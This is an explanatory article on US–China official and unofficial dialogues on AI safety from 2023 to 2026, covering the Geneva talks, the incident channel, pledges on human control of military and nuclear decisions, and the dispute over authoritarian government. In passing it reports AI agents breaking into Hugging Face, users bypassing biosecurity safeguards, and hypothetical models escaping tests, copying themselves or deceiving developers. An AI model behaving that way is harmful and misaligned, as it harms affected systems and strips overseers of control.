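# US–China cooperation on AI safety and the dispute over authoritarian government

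## What AI safety talks between the United States and China are about

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2023 their officials and scientists have talked, with interruptions, about AI safety. This means preventing serious harm from AI, whether through deliberate misuse, accidents or a loss of human control. The two governments held their first formal round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The channel is part of a new bilateral dialogue on "superintelligence", or SI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes "superintelligence" as the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, though elsewhere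 the word means AI far beyond human ability.

### Why these two countries

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies in the United States and China make nearly all of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. South Korea came third with 5, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier" because the research group Epoch AI, which compiles the list by hand, includes models for historical importance or heavy citation as well as for performance. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its ranking in October, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models, whose developers publish the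 trained parameters for anyone to download.

How far China trails matters because much of the American argument about cooperation is over how much of its lead the United States can give up for the sake of caution. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis ranking and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* put the possible lag at up to nine months, compared with three to six in September. Some of that widening probably comes from the ranking's October revision, which replaced several of the component tests and increased the gap between the top model and the top open-weight model from 3 points to 12.

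Private companies built more than 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. The two governments are therefore negotiating about a technology that they did not design and that their officials often understand less well than the engineers who built it.

### Dangers that cross borders

Cyberattack is the danger with the most evidence. A model that finds software flaws can help its user repair or exploit them, and an attacker can be in a different country from the model's developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including Americans and Chinese. It reports that new models raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Chinese models have been weaker at this work. American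 and British government testers examined Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of their tests, which measures whether a model can turn a given flaw into a complete working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. But the Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so an attack capability that one American company restricts access to today may be free to download within a year.

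Biological misuse means using AI to help make a pathogen or toxin. Casper and colleagues write that models now outperform experts with doctorates on some benchmarks, and that users can consistently bypass developers' safeguards. High scores on these written or simulated tests do not show that a novice could carry out the laboratory work. But an epidemic would spread across borders, and neither government gains if a third party acquires the means to start one.

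Accidents and loss of control overlap. An accident is harm that nobody intended, while loss of control means that people can no longer correct a system or shut it down. An incident in July 2026 had elements of both. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chinese institutions write about this danger too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception and self-replication among the catastrophic risks. It adds that nobody yet understands well what conditions could trigger them, and it gives first priority to crime, false information and failures of critical systems.

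The same report acknowledges that military uses are important but does not cover them. The fear is that commanders under wartime pressure will come to depend on AI recommendations and escalate a conflict by acting on a mistaken one before anybody can check it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that analysts still lack concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

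### The channels, and two sources of friction

Talks between governments, such as those in Geneva in 2024, are called official or Track I dialogue. Unofficial or Track II dialogue takes place between experts who do not represent their governments. When officials join in a private capacity, it is usually called Track 1.5. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, are unofficial. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that participants at their London meeting in April 2026 called on states to recognise AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat and to coordinate the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. Such a statement is not binding, but it shows officials which proposals experts from both countries can already accept.

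Two disputes keep complicating the talks. One concerns US export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related services. Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, is the most advanced one that Chinese buyers can obtain, and they need a licence for it. In mid-November 2026 Washington also tightened the rules on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept chip controls out of their September proposal for the system. But Beijing can hardly ignore the controls, because access to chips strongly affects how fast Chinese laboratories can progress.

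The other dispute is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A laboratory sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves part of the cost of reaching the same ability alone. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on a large scale. Beijing called the charge groundless.

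### Who handles the subject in each government

In Washington, different offices hold the technical knowledge and the power to act on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let it examine their systems, but it grants no licences and cannot stop a release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis of both countries' bureaucracies. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept the approach voluntary and authorised no mandatory licensing. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count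 as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Treasury helps design this framework and has a much larger role in dealing with China. Bessent runs the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule that the Commerce Department issued, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. *A Pragmatic Roadmap* expresses doubt that Bessent's small staff can easily coordinate every agency that wants to take part.

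In China, the Cyberspace Administration supervises online content, data security and algorithms, and companies that offer generative AI to the public must go through its filing system, which includes security assessments. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The Foreign Ministry represents China in international AI talks and led its side in Geneva, but it lacks technical staff and does not have the rank to direct the Cyberspace Administration, the security ministries or the army. It relies on think tanks and universities for expertise. Many of these belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that Chinese institutions unveiled in February 2025 and that includes Tsinghua University's governance institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA has no regulatory power and does not test models itself,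 though several of its members do. Bessent's counterpart in the 2026 talks, Vice Premier He Lifeng, is an economic official who oversees trade negotiations with the United States.

CAISI therefore has no exact counterpart in Beijing, and the officials who meet are economic negotiators on both sides. Asia Society's analysts call the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap": the people who can evaluate a model are often not the people who can commit their government. They wrote before the September summit, but nothing agreed there gave either country a single agency that can do both.

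### What "authoritarian government" means in this dispute

Authoritarian government is rule without competitive elections or independent checks, such as courts and newspapers that can act against the rulers. In arguments about AI, the phrase nearly always refers to China's one-party system and its control of information. Critics of cooperation make three complaints based on it, often without distinguishing them.

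One complaint is about how China uses AI at home, above all for censorship and surveillance. The complaint has force because Zhuang, whose agency approves chatbots for public release, also helps run the party's Propaganda Department. Some critics object on principle to making such a government look respectable, and others fear that a shared standard for "safe" AI would include Beijing's idea of harmful speech. Neither objection implies that Chinese officials would ignore a warning about an AI system attacking power grids in both countries.

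A different complaint is that Beijing's promises cannot be trusted. Where no opposition party, independent court or free press can expose a broken promise, outsiders depend more on verification, meaning ways of checking that a party keeps its agreements. Emergency lines between the two countries also have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that an alert system does not need strategic trust first, because it rests on weaknesses that both countries share. That argument is reasonable for an alert system but weak for an agreement to limit how powerful models may become, because a country that cheated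 could gain a lasting advantage.

The complaint that matters most to American AI companies is about what the world would look like if China's AI led it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a September 2026 essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the whole world, and that democracies must keep their advantage "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down safely. Qian answers in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough, so "get ahead first" may become a permanent reason to delay caution. China's Foreign Ministry, asked about Amodei's essay, said that spreading threat narratives would only disrupt global AI governance, according to an interview in The Indian Express with the technology analyst Poe Zhao.

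Different complaints about China lead to different policies. Doubt that Beijing will keep its promises is a reason for better ways to check that it does, and good enough checks would resolve that doubt. Fear of a world led by China is a reason for chip controls even if China keeps every promise. Objections to censorship affect what the two governments might jointly endorse, but have little bearing on whether they should exchange warnings.

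The Geneva channel between the United States and China did not survive the change of US administration in January 2025, but the two governments were talking again in 2026. A common account holds that cooperation on AI safety broke down over authoritarian government. However, the same party held power in Beijing throughout, and chips, distillation, commercial rivalry and the thin staffing of the talks could also explain the interruption. This leaves open whether cooperation broke down and, if it did, whether China's political system was the reason.

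## The official talks from 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on 15 November 2023, at the Filoli estate near San Francisco, that their governments would hold talks on AI. A day earlier, people familiar with the preparations had said that the talks would probably be Track 1 or Track 1.5, and one of them thought a working group on AI guardrails might result, according to Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023). The leaders announced less than that. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives no agenda or date, and the two sides took six months to arrange a first meeting.

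### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American delegation. Asia Society's analysts point out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry chose its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which manages relations with the United States, rather than its arms control department to lead the Chinese side. According to Xinhua's *China, US to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the ministry had described the agenda as technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", the last of which left each side free to raise its own grievances.

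The two governments published separate statements after the talks and no joint text. According to the White House, the delegations exchanged views on their approaches to AI safety and risk management, and the Americans stressed that AI systems must be safe, secure and trustworthy. The Americans also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement omits the concerns about Chinese misuse. According to the ministry, the Chinese delegates protested against American restrictions on China's AI sector and asked for the United Nations to be the main venue for governing AI. The American statement omits the UN proposal. Both governments described the exchange as constructive and wanted to keep communicating.

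The American complaint about misuse of AI is the nearest thing in the Geneva documents to an objection to authoritarian government, but White House officials did not specify which misuse they meant. If they meant surveillance of Chinese citizens, they were objecting to how the party rules, but they could have raised hacking or military use with any rival state. The Chinese complaint about American restrictions was more specific, since the main ones at the time were the export controls on chips.

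Some American commentators say the talks achieved little because the United States brought technical specialists to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted. The two governments' statements are consistent with that account, but also with each government writing mainly for readers at home. Neither statement set a date for another round, and none took place in the remaining eight months of Biden's term.

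### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi reached one substantive agreement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the pledge. In mid-2026, Asia Society analysts called it the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

The pledge covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It leaves governments free to use AI in early warning, intelligence analysis or advice to commanders, any of which could influence that decision. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, describes the pledge as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, which is a little broader than what the leaders affirmed. The pledge required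 no change in American policy, which already called for a human decision, and it includes no way to verify that either side complies. Still, both governments put the same commitment in writing, which is not true of any of the 2026 agreements on military AI.

### The lapse after January 2025

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that excessive regulation could paralyse the development of AI. Camp and Bachman wrote that by April the administration had not indicated whether it would continue the dialogue with China. They suggested putting AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between the two presidents, as either a symbolic gesture or a way to restart talks. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October and reached an understanding on trade, but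 their governments did not announce a new AI dialogue until May 2026. The next official session took place 28 months after the Geneva meeting.

Neither government seems to have announced or officially explained the end of the Geneva dialogue. The most developed account comes from Asia Society's analysts, who attribute the lapse to a gap between expertise and authority. They divide the governance of frontier models into five functions: technical evaluation, national security review, industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and political approval. No agency in either country performs all five. Diplomats and National Security Council staff conducted the Geneva talks without support from a testing body or any power over the release of models.

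For example, if the delegates had wanted to agree on which test result should oblige one government to warn the other, they would have needed technical evaluators to design the test, security agencies to accept that a rival would learn the result, and someone close to each president to approve the commitment. The delegates had no authority to order any of this. When Biden's officials left and the State Department envoy's position disappeared, no permanent institution had a reason to continue the talks.

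Washington had the expertise at the time. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in April 2024, one month before the Geneva talks. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry's low rank was another obstacle, and the officials with the most influence over AI policy rarely meet Americans. Asia Society gives the example of Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, whose posts give him influence over the commission above the Cyberspace Administration.

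This only partly explains why the talks stopped. A new administration that distrusted AI regulation might have dropped a well-staffed dialogue too. The two presidents also restarted the talks in 2026, although neither government had closed the gap. CAISI, the American testing centre, was in some disorder that year. In April the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. It seems likelier that the gap explains why the talks yield so little and are so easy to drop, while the decision to hold them depends on the presidents. Asia Society's analysts limit their own claim and regard mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental.

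### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This confirmed what Bessent had already told the press, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* notes. SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both countries feared terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology. Neither government had to present addressing this concern as a concession.

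Only Beijing made the dialogue a formal outcome of the summit. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no equivalent American statement and no time frame in the Chinese one. Trump's comments on the flight home suggested that the leaders had discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that they had not discussed chip export controls, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joined the delegation at the last minute. China's objection to those controls had divided the Geneva meeting.

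Asia Society's analysts took Washington's silence as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready for the talks. The White House may also have been reluctant to publicize discussions with Beijing about AI rules while it resisted such rules at home. The two governments held the dialogue four months later.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the AI dialogue in New York on Sunday 20 September, during the eighth round of their trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI only in its last sentence. Four days later, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper.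 The Foreign Ministry had run the Geneva round as part of diplomacy with Washington, whereas the delegations in New York were also dealing with tariff cuts and a new trade council.

The new arrangement has an advantage over the Geneva talks because Bessent and He report to leaders who have given them real authority over the relationship. Neither is an expert on AI, so the gap that Asia Society described remains. A dialogue that depends on trade negotiators can also suffer when trade relations worsen.

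American officials proposed an alert system at the New York talks for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xi was in Washington on a state visit from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then announced a standing dialogue and an incident channel. The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday night (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day in a short bulletin, *Urgent* (2026).

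| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits; next exchange by November 2026 | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits; next round in November |
| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
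| Further agenda | Bessent, in November: testing models before release, and human authority over consequential decisions | Neither subject in the public summary |

The American and Chinese texts match closely on the dialogue and the channel, which is an improvement on May, but the American text says "SI" where the Chinese text says "AI". Trump told reporters that "artificial" means fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and the White House presented the new term as accepted by both leaders. Chinese officials continued to write "AI" in September and November. The difference matters because "SI" usually means something much stronger outside the administration, and neither government has published a definition. An American official could in principle argue that a failure of an ordinary chatbot is not an "SI incident", while the Chinese wording would plainly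 include it.

### What the incident channel commits each side to

The September texts establish that a channel should exist. In November Bessent added that each government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He described the channel as still being set up. As of 17 November, the public documents did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what a government should do when it received an alert.

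Those omissions would matter in practice. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an American company's AI agents attacked a platform used by developers in many countries, including China. Under Bessent's description, Washington might have had to warn Beijing because the models were American. Under the narrower proposal from New York, officials would first have had to decide that the attack threatened national security. Open-weight models are a harder case. If a criminal in a third country uses a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, it is unclear whether the incident involves one of China's models, and Beijing might learn of it later than Washington.

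Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that EconoTimes summarises, argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to send an alert and how to respond to one. One government could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack. Alerts are meant to prevent this, but sending one is awkward. If an American model escaped from a test and entered a Chinese network, the United States would have to admit the intrusion to give the alert, and Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe that it was an accident. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested beginning with small exchanges of technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust between the governments could slow even that.

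The two sides moved faster on another promise from the Washington summit. They agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and their existing working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI channel's slower start is not surprising, because it lacked the members, remit and three earlier meetings that the military group already had.

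### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and on the same day as a three-way meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin. China's readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and a plan to write an "action plan" for the overall relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The US had not yet published its account. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

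On CNBC the next day, Bessent gave a more specific account of a pledge on military decisions. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Trump told reporters at the White House that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and he spoke elsewhere of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

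Bessent's two formulations differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing one target in a battle, while "major military actions" could mean only the decision to begin a large operation, after which machines might select every target. The wider version is hard to reconcile with American plans, since Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier. The narrower version would place few limits on either army. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, also points out that the Americans have not explained whether a commander may approve a whole operation or must confirm each strike.

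The Chinese text does not settle the matter, because its phrase about human control is general and sets no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how the arrangement that Bessent described would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Beijing's wording is compatible with Bessent's account, and he sat beside Trump at the meeting, so there is no particular reason to think he invented it. But the public record of the arrangement is one participant's oral summary. The Lima pledge was narrower, but both governments put it in writing, so an official could at least quote it to hold the other side to its word.

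### The session due in November

Both governments had promised that the AI dialogue would meet again in or by November. As of 17 November, neither had announced a date, EconoTimes reported. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, states that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were working out the agenda and participants within the trade mechanism, but it gives no source for the date. On 24 November, a photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the next dialogue as planned for that month.

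By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of a session on 27 November or any other day, and no news report of one had surfaced. The officials may have met quietly, or they may have decided that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen made a formal session like the one in Geneva unnecessary. The Straits Times reported that Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If it replaced a formal session, the results were the Chinese promise of more cooperation and the military pledge that Bessent described.

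The session may also have slipped because of trade. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. China's Commerce Ministry replied on 26 November, one day before the date in the UDN report, that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures", according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The same ministry had announced the AI session in September, and the same negotiators handle both trade and AI. The timing is suggestive, but no official has linked the delay to the tariffs. China did not break off contact, and it extended the suspension of its ban on certain mineral exports until 27 January 2027, 17 days after the trade truce ends. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could report on the dialogue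 or set a new date.

### Interruptions and their causes

Neither government gave China's political system as the reason in any of the cases in the table below. This is limited evidence that the system played no part, because in most cases neither government gave any reason, and officials who distrust one-party rule can let a dialogue lapse without saying why. The American complaint at Geneva about Chinese misuse of AI comes closest, but Washington did not present it as grounds for ending the talks. Analysts who have proposed causes point to staffing, the change of administration, and disputes over trade and chips.

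| Date | What lapsed or did not follow | Documented cause | China's political system the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | Second round of the Geneva dialogue | No official cause; some commentators blame mismatched agendas | No |
| January 2025 to May 2026 | The Geneva dialogue itself | Change of US administration, which had not said by April 2025 whether it would continue; Asia Society blames a lack of technical capacity and authority | No |
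| May to September 2026 | First session of the dialogue announced after the Beijing summit | No official cause; China set no time frame and the United States issued no matching statement | No |
| From September 2026 | Staffing, threshold and procedure for the incident channel | No official cause; the two sides were still setting it up in November | No |
| November 2026 | Written text of the pledge on military decisions | No official cause | No |
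| November 2026 | Formal session of the AI dialogue | No official cause and no public record of a meeting; a new tariff dispute began on 25 November | No |

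## Three-way and unofficial dialogues

On 19 November 2026, the day of their own meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met with Russian President Vladimir Putin for an hour and a half. The leaders of the three countries had never met together before. Reports in the preceding weeks had suggested that AI would be one of their main subjects.

### AI at the Shenzhen summit

Officials from the three governments spent weeks looking for topics they could agree on. They largely dropped Ukraine and the Korean peninsula and concentrated on AI in nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report based on unnamed sources, describes the aim as rules to prevent automated decisions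 on using nuclear weapons. Moscow was wary because such rules could limit its military freedom of action. Three days before the summit, Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Moscow institute IMEMO, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that it was inadvisable to discuss AI in critical weapons systems at the meeting.

The declaration that the leaders released does not mention AI. The full text, in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has a short preamble and four points. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined fuel, and agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. In the fourth point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

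Xi, Putin and Trump discussed AI at their summit. Putin told reporters afterwards that everyone had broadly agreed to pay attention to some uses of AI so that they would not threaten security, according to the Russian news agency Prime. The agency's headline overstated this as an agreement on the safe use of AI. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), mentions AI only once, when Putin offers to strengthen international cooperation on governing it.

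It is unclear why the nuclear proposal disappeared. Russia may have been cautious, and the unnamed sources may have exaggerated how far the talks had gone. Objections to authoritarian government do not seem to have stopped the proposal, since Trump was willing to issue a joint declaration with Xi and Putin. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, called the summit "a betrayal of the United States", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. His criticism came after the text was finished, but criticism of that kind could make a later three-way agreement harder to defend in Washington.

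### What three-way talks could add, and why China resists them

Russia was not part of the Lima pledge on human control of nuclear launches. Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000 warheads, and China has an estimated 600 or more. American commanders have to plan for Russian missiles as well as Chinese ones, so China's promise alone cannot reassure them that no rival will hand launch decisions to software.

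Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who also defended an alert system, has proposed extending the Lima pledge to Russia, Britain and France and taking it to the United Nations. He also wants the United States and China to agree on more detailed ways of assessing and controlling the risks, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. A workable agreement would therefore have to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones. For example, it might let software sort radar data but require officers to confirm any attack warning with a second source.

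China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way cuts in nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It usually says that Washington and Moscow must first make deep reductions. Eight days before the summit, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that the Chinese authorities opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026). Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons.

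The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen left out China's demand that the United States and Russia make nuclear cuts first. One omission is weak evidence of a new policy, and Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China still insists on the condition.

This objection concerns the number of warheads, so it has much less force against a rule on AI. A promise that a person will approve every launch would not require China to give up any warheads, and Beijing has already made that promise to Washington. Before the Beijing summit in May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) similarly argued that Trump and Xi could make progress by telling each other how they thought AI might escalate a nuclear crisis, even though China would not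 discuss the size of its arsenal.

One drawback of including AI in a wider nuclear dialogue is that disputes unrelated to AI can end the talks. American and Chinese officials last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the Russian invasion of Ukraine, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

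The dialogue promised in Shenzhen has no timetable. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would stay in contact at working level, and Xi proposed mechanisms for communicating in a crisis. Putin called the format useful but said the leaders had not agreed to meet regularly, according to TASS's *Russia-US-China summit and Russia-US relations*. Neither the declaration nor the Chinese account mentions a standing three-way channel on AI, existing or new.

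### The main unofficial dialogues

Experts outside government have met far more often. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety, counts twelve unofficial dialogues on the subject between China and the West.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began one of the longest-running unofficial dialogues, on AI and national security, in October 2019. They have held twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus prize essay by Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations. The rounds continued through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president.

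The most tangible result is a glossary, which the two institutions published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. It sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side without trying to merge them. Negotiators can use it to check whether both sides mean the same thing by a term before putting it in an agreement.

The Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Scientists who have taken part include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Participants have issued a joint statement after each meeting.

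| Meeting | Main points of the statement |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Governments should register models above a set level of capability; leading developers should spend at least a third of their research budget on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving its developers |
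| Venice, September 2024 | States should prepare together for AI emergencies, require developers to show that their models are safe, and pay for independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give assurances of safety before deployment; states should agree on red lines that others can check; the main worry is AI that deceives people |
| London, April 2026 | States should treat AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat and coordinate the screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

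In Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a specific list of forbidden AI behaviours. The list omits censorship and surveillance, on which they would probably have disagreed. It also has no thresholds, so an agent that copies itself to another server during a test could count as either a breach or a useful finding.

Other meetings have included AI companies. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings, and Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions sent representatives. One person present said that American, British and Chinese officials knew of the talks. The Chinese participants included people who advised on the country's AI policy, but the large developers Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance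 did not take part.

Smaller visits continue. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip to China in late April 2026 by three American researchers to discuss loss of control over AI. They went as private experts and, in their words, "made the American case" on the risk.

### How an unofficial dialogue works

A think tank, university or non-profit organisation usually runs unofficial dialogues with a partner in the other country, and private donors pay for them. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, for example, fund the Brookings–Tsinghua rounds, so neither government can end the series by cutting a budget. The organisers choose the participants, who are typically professors, technical researchers and former officials.

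Organisers commonly apply the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A Chinese scholar can then test an idea that is not yet policy, and an American can concede a point without being publicly named. However, outsiders see only the agreed statement, if there is one, and cannot tell which points were disputed or who made concessions.

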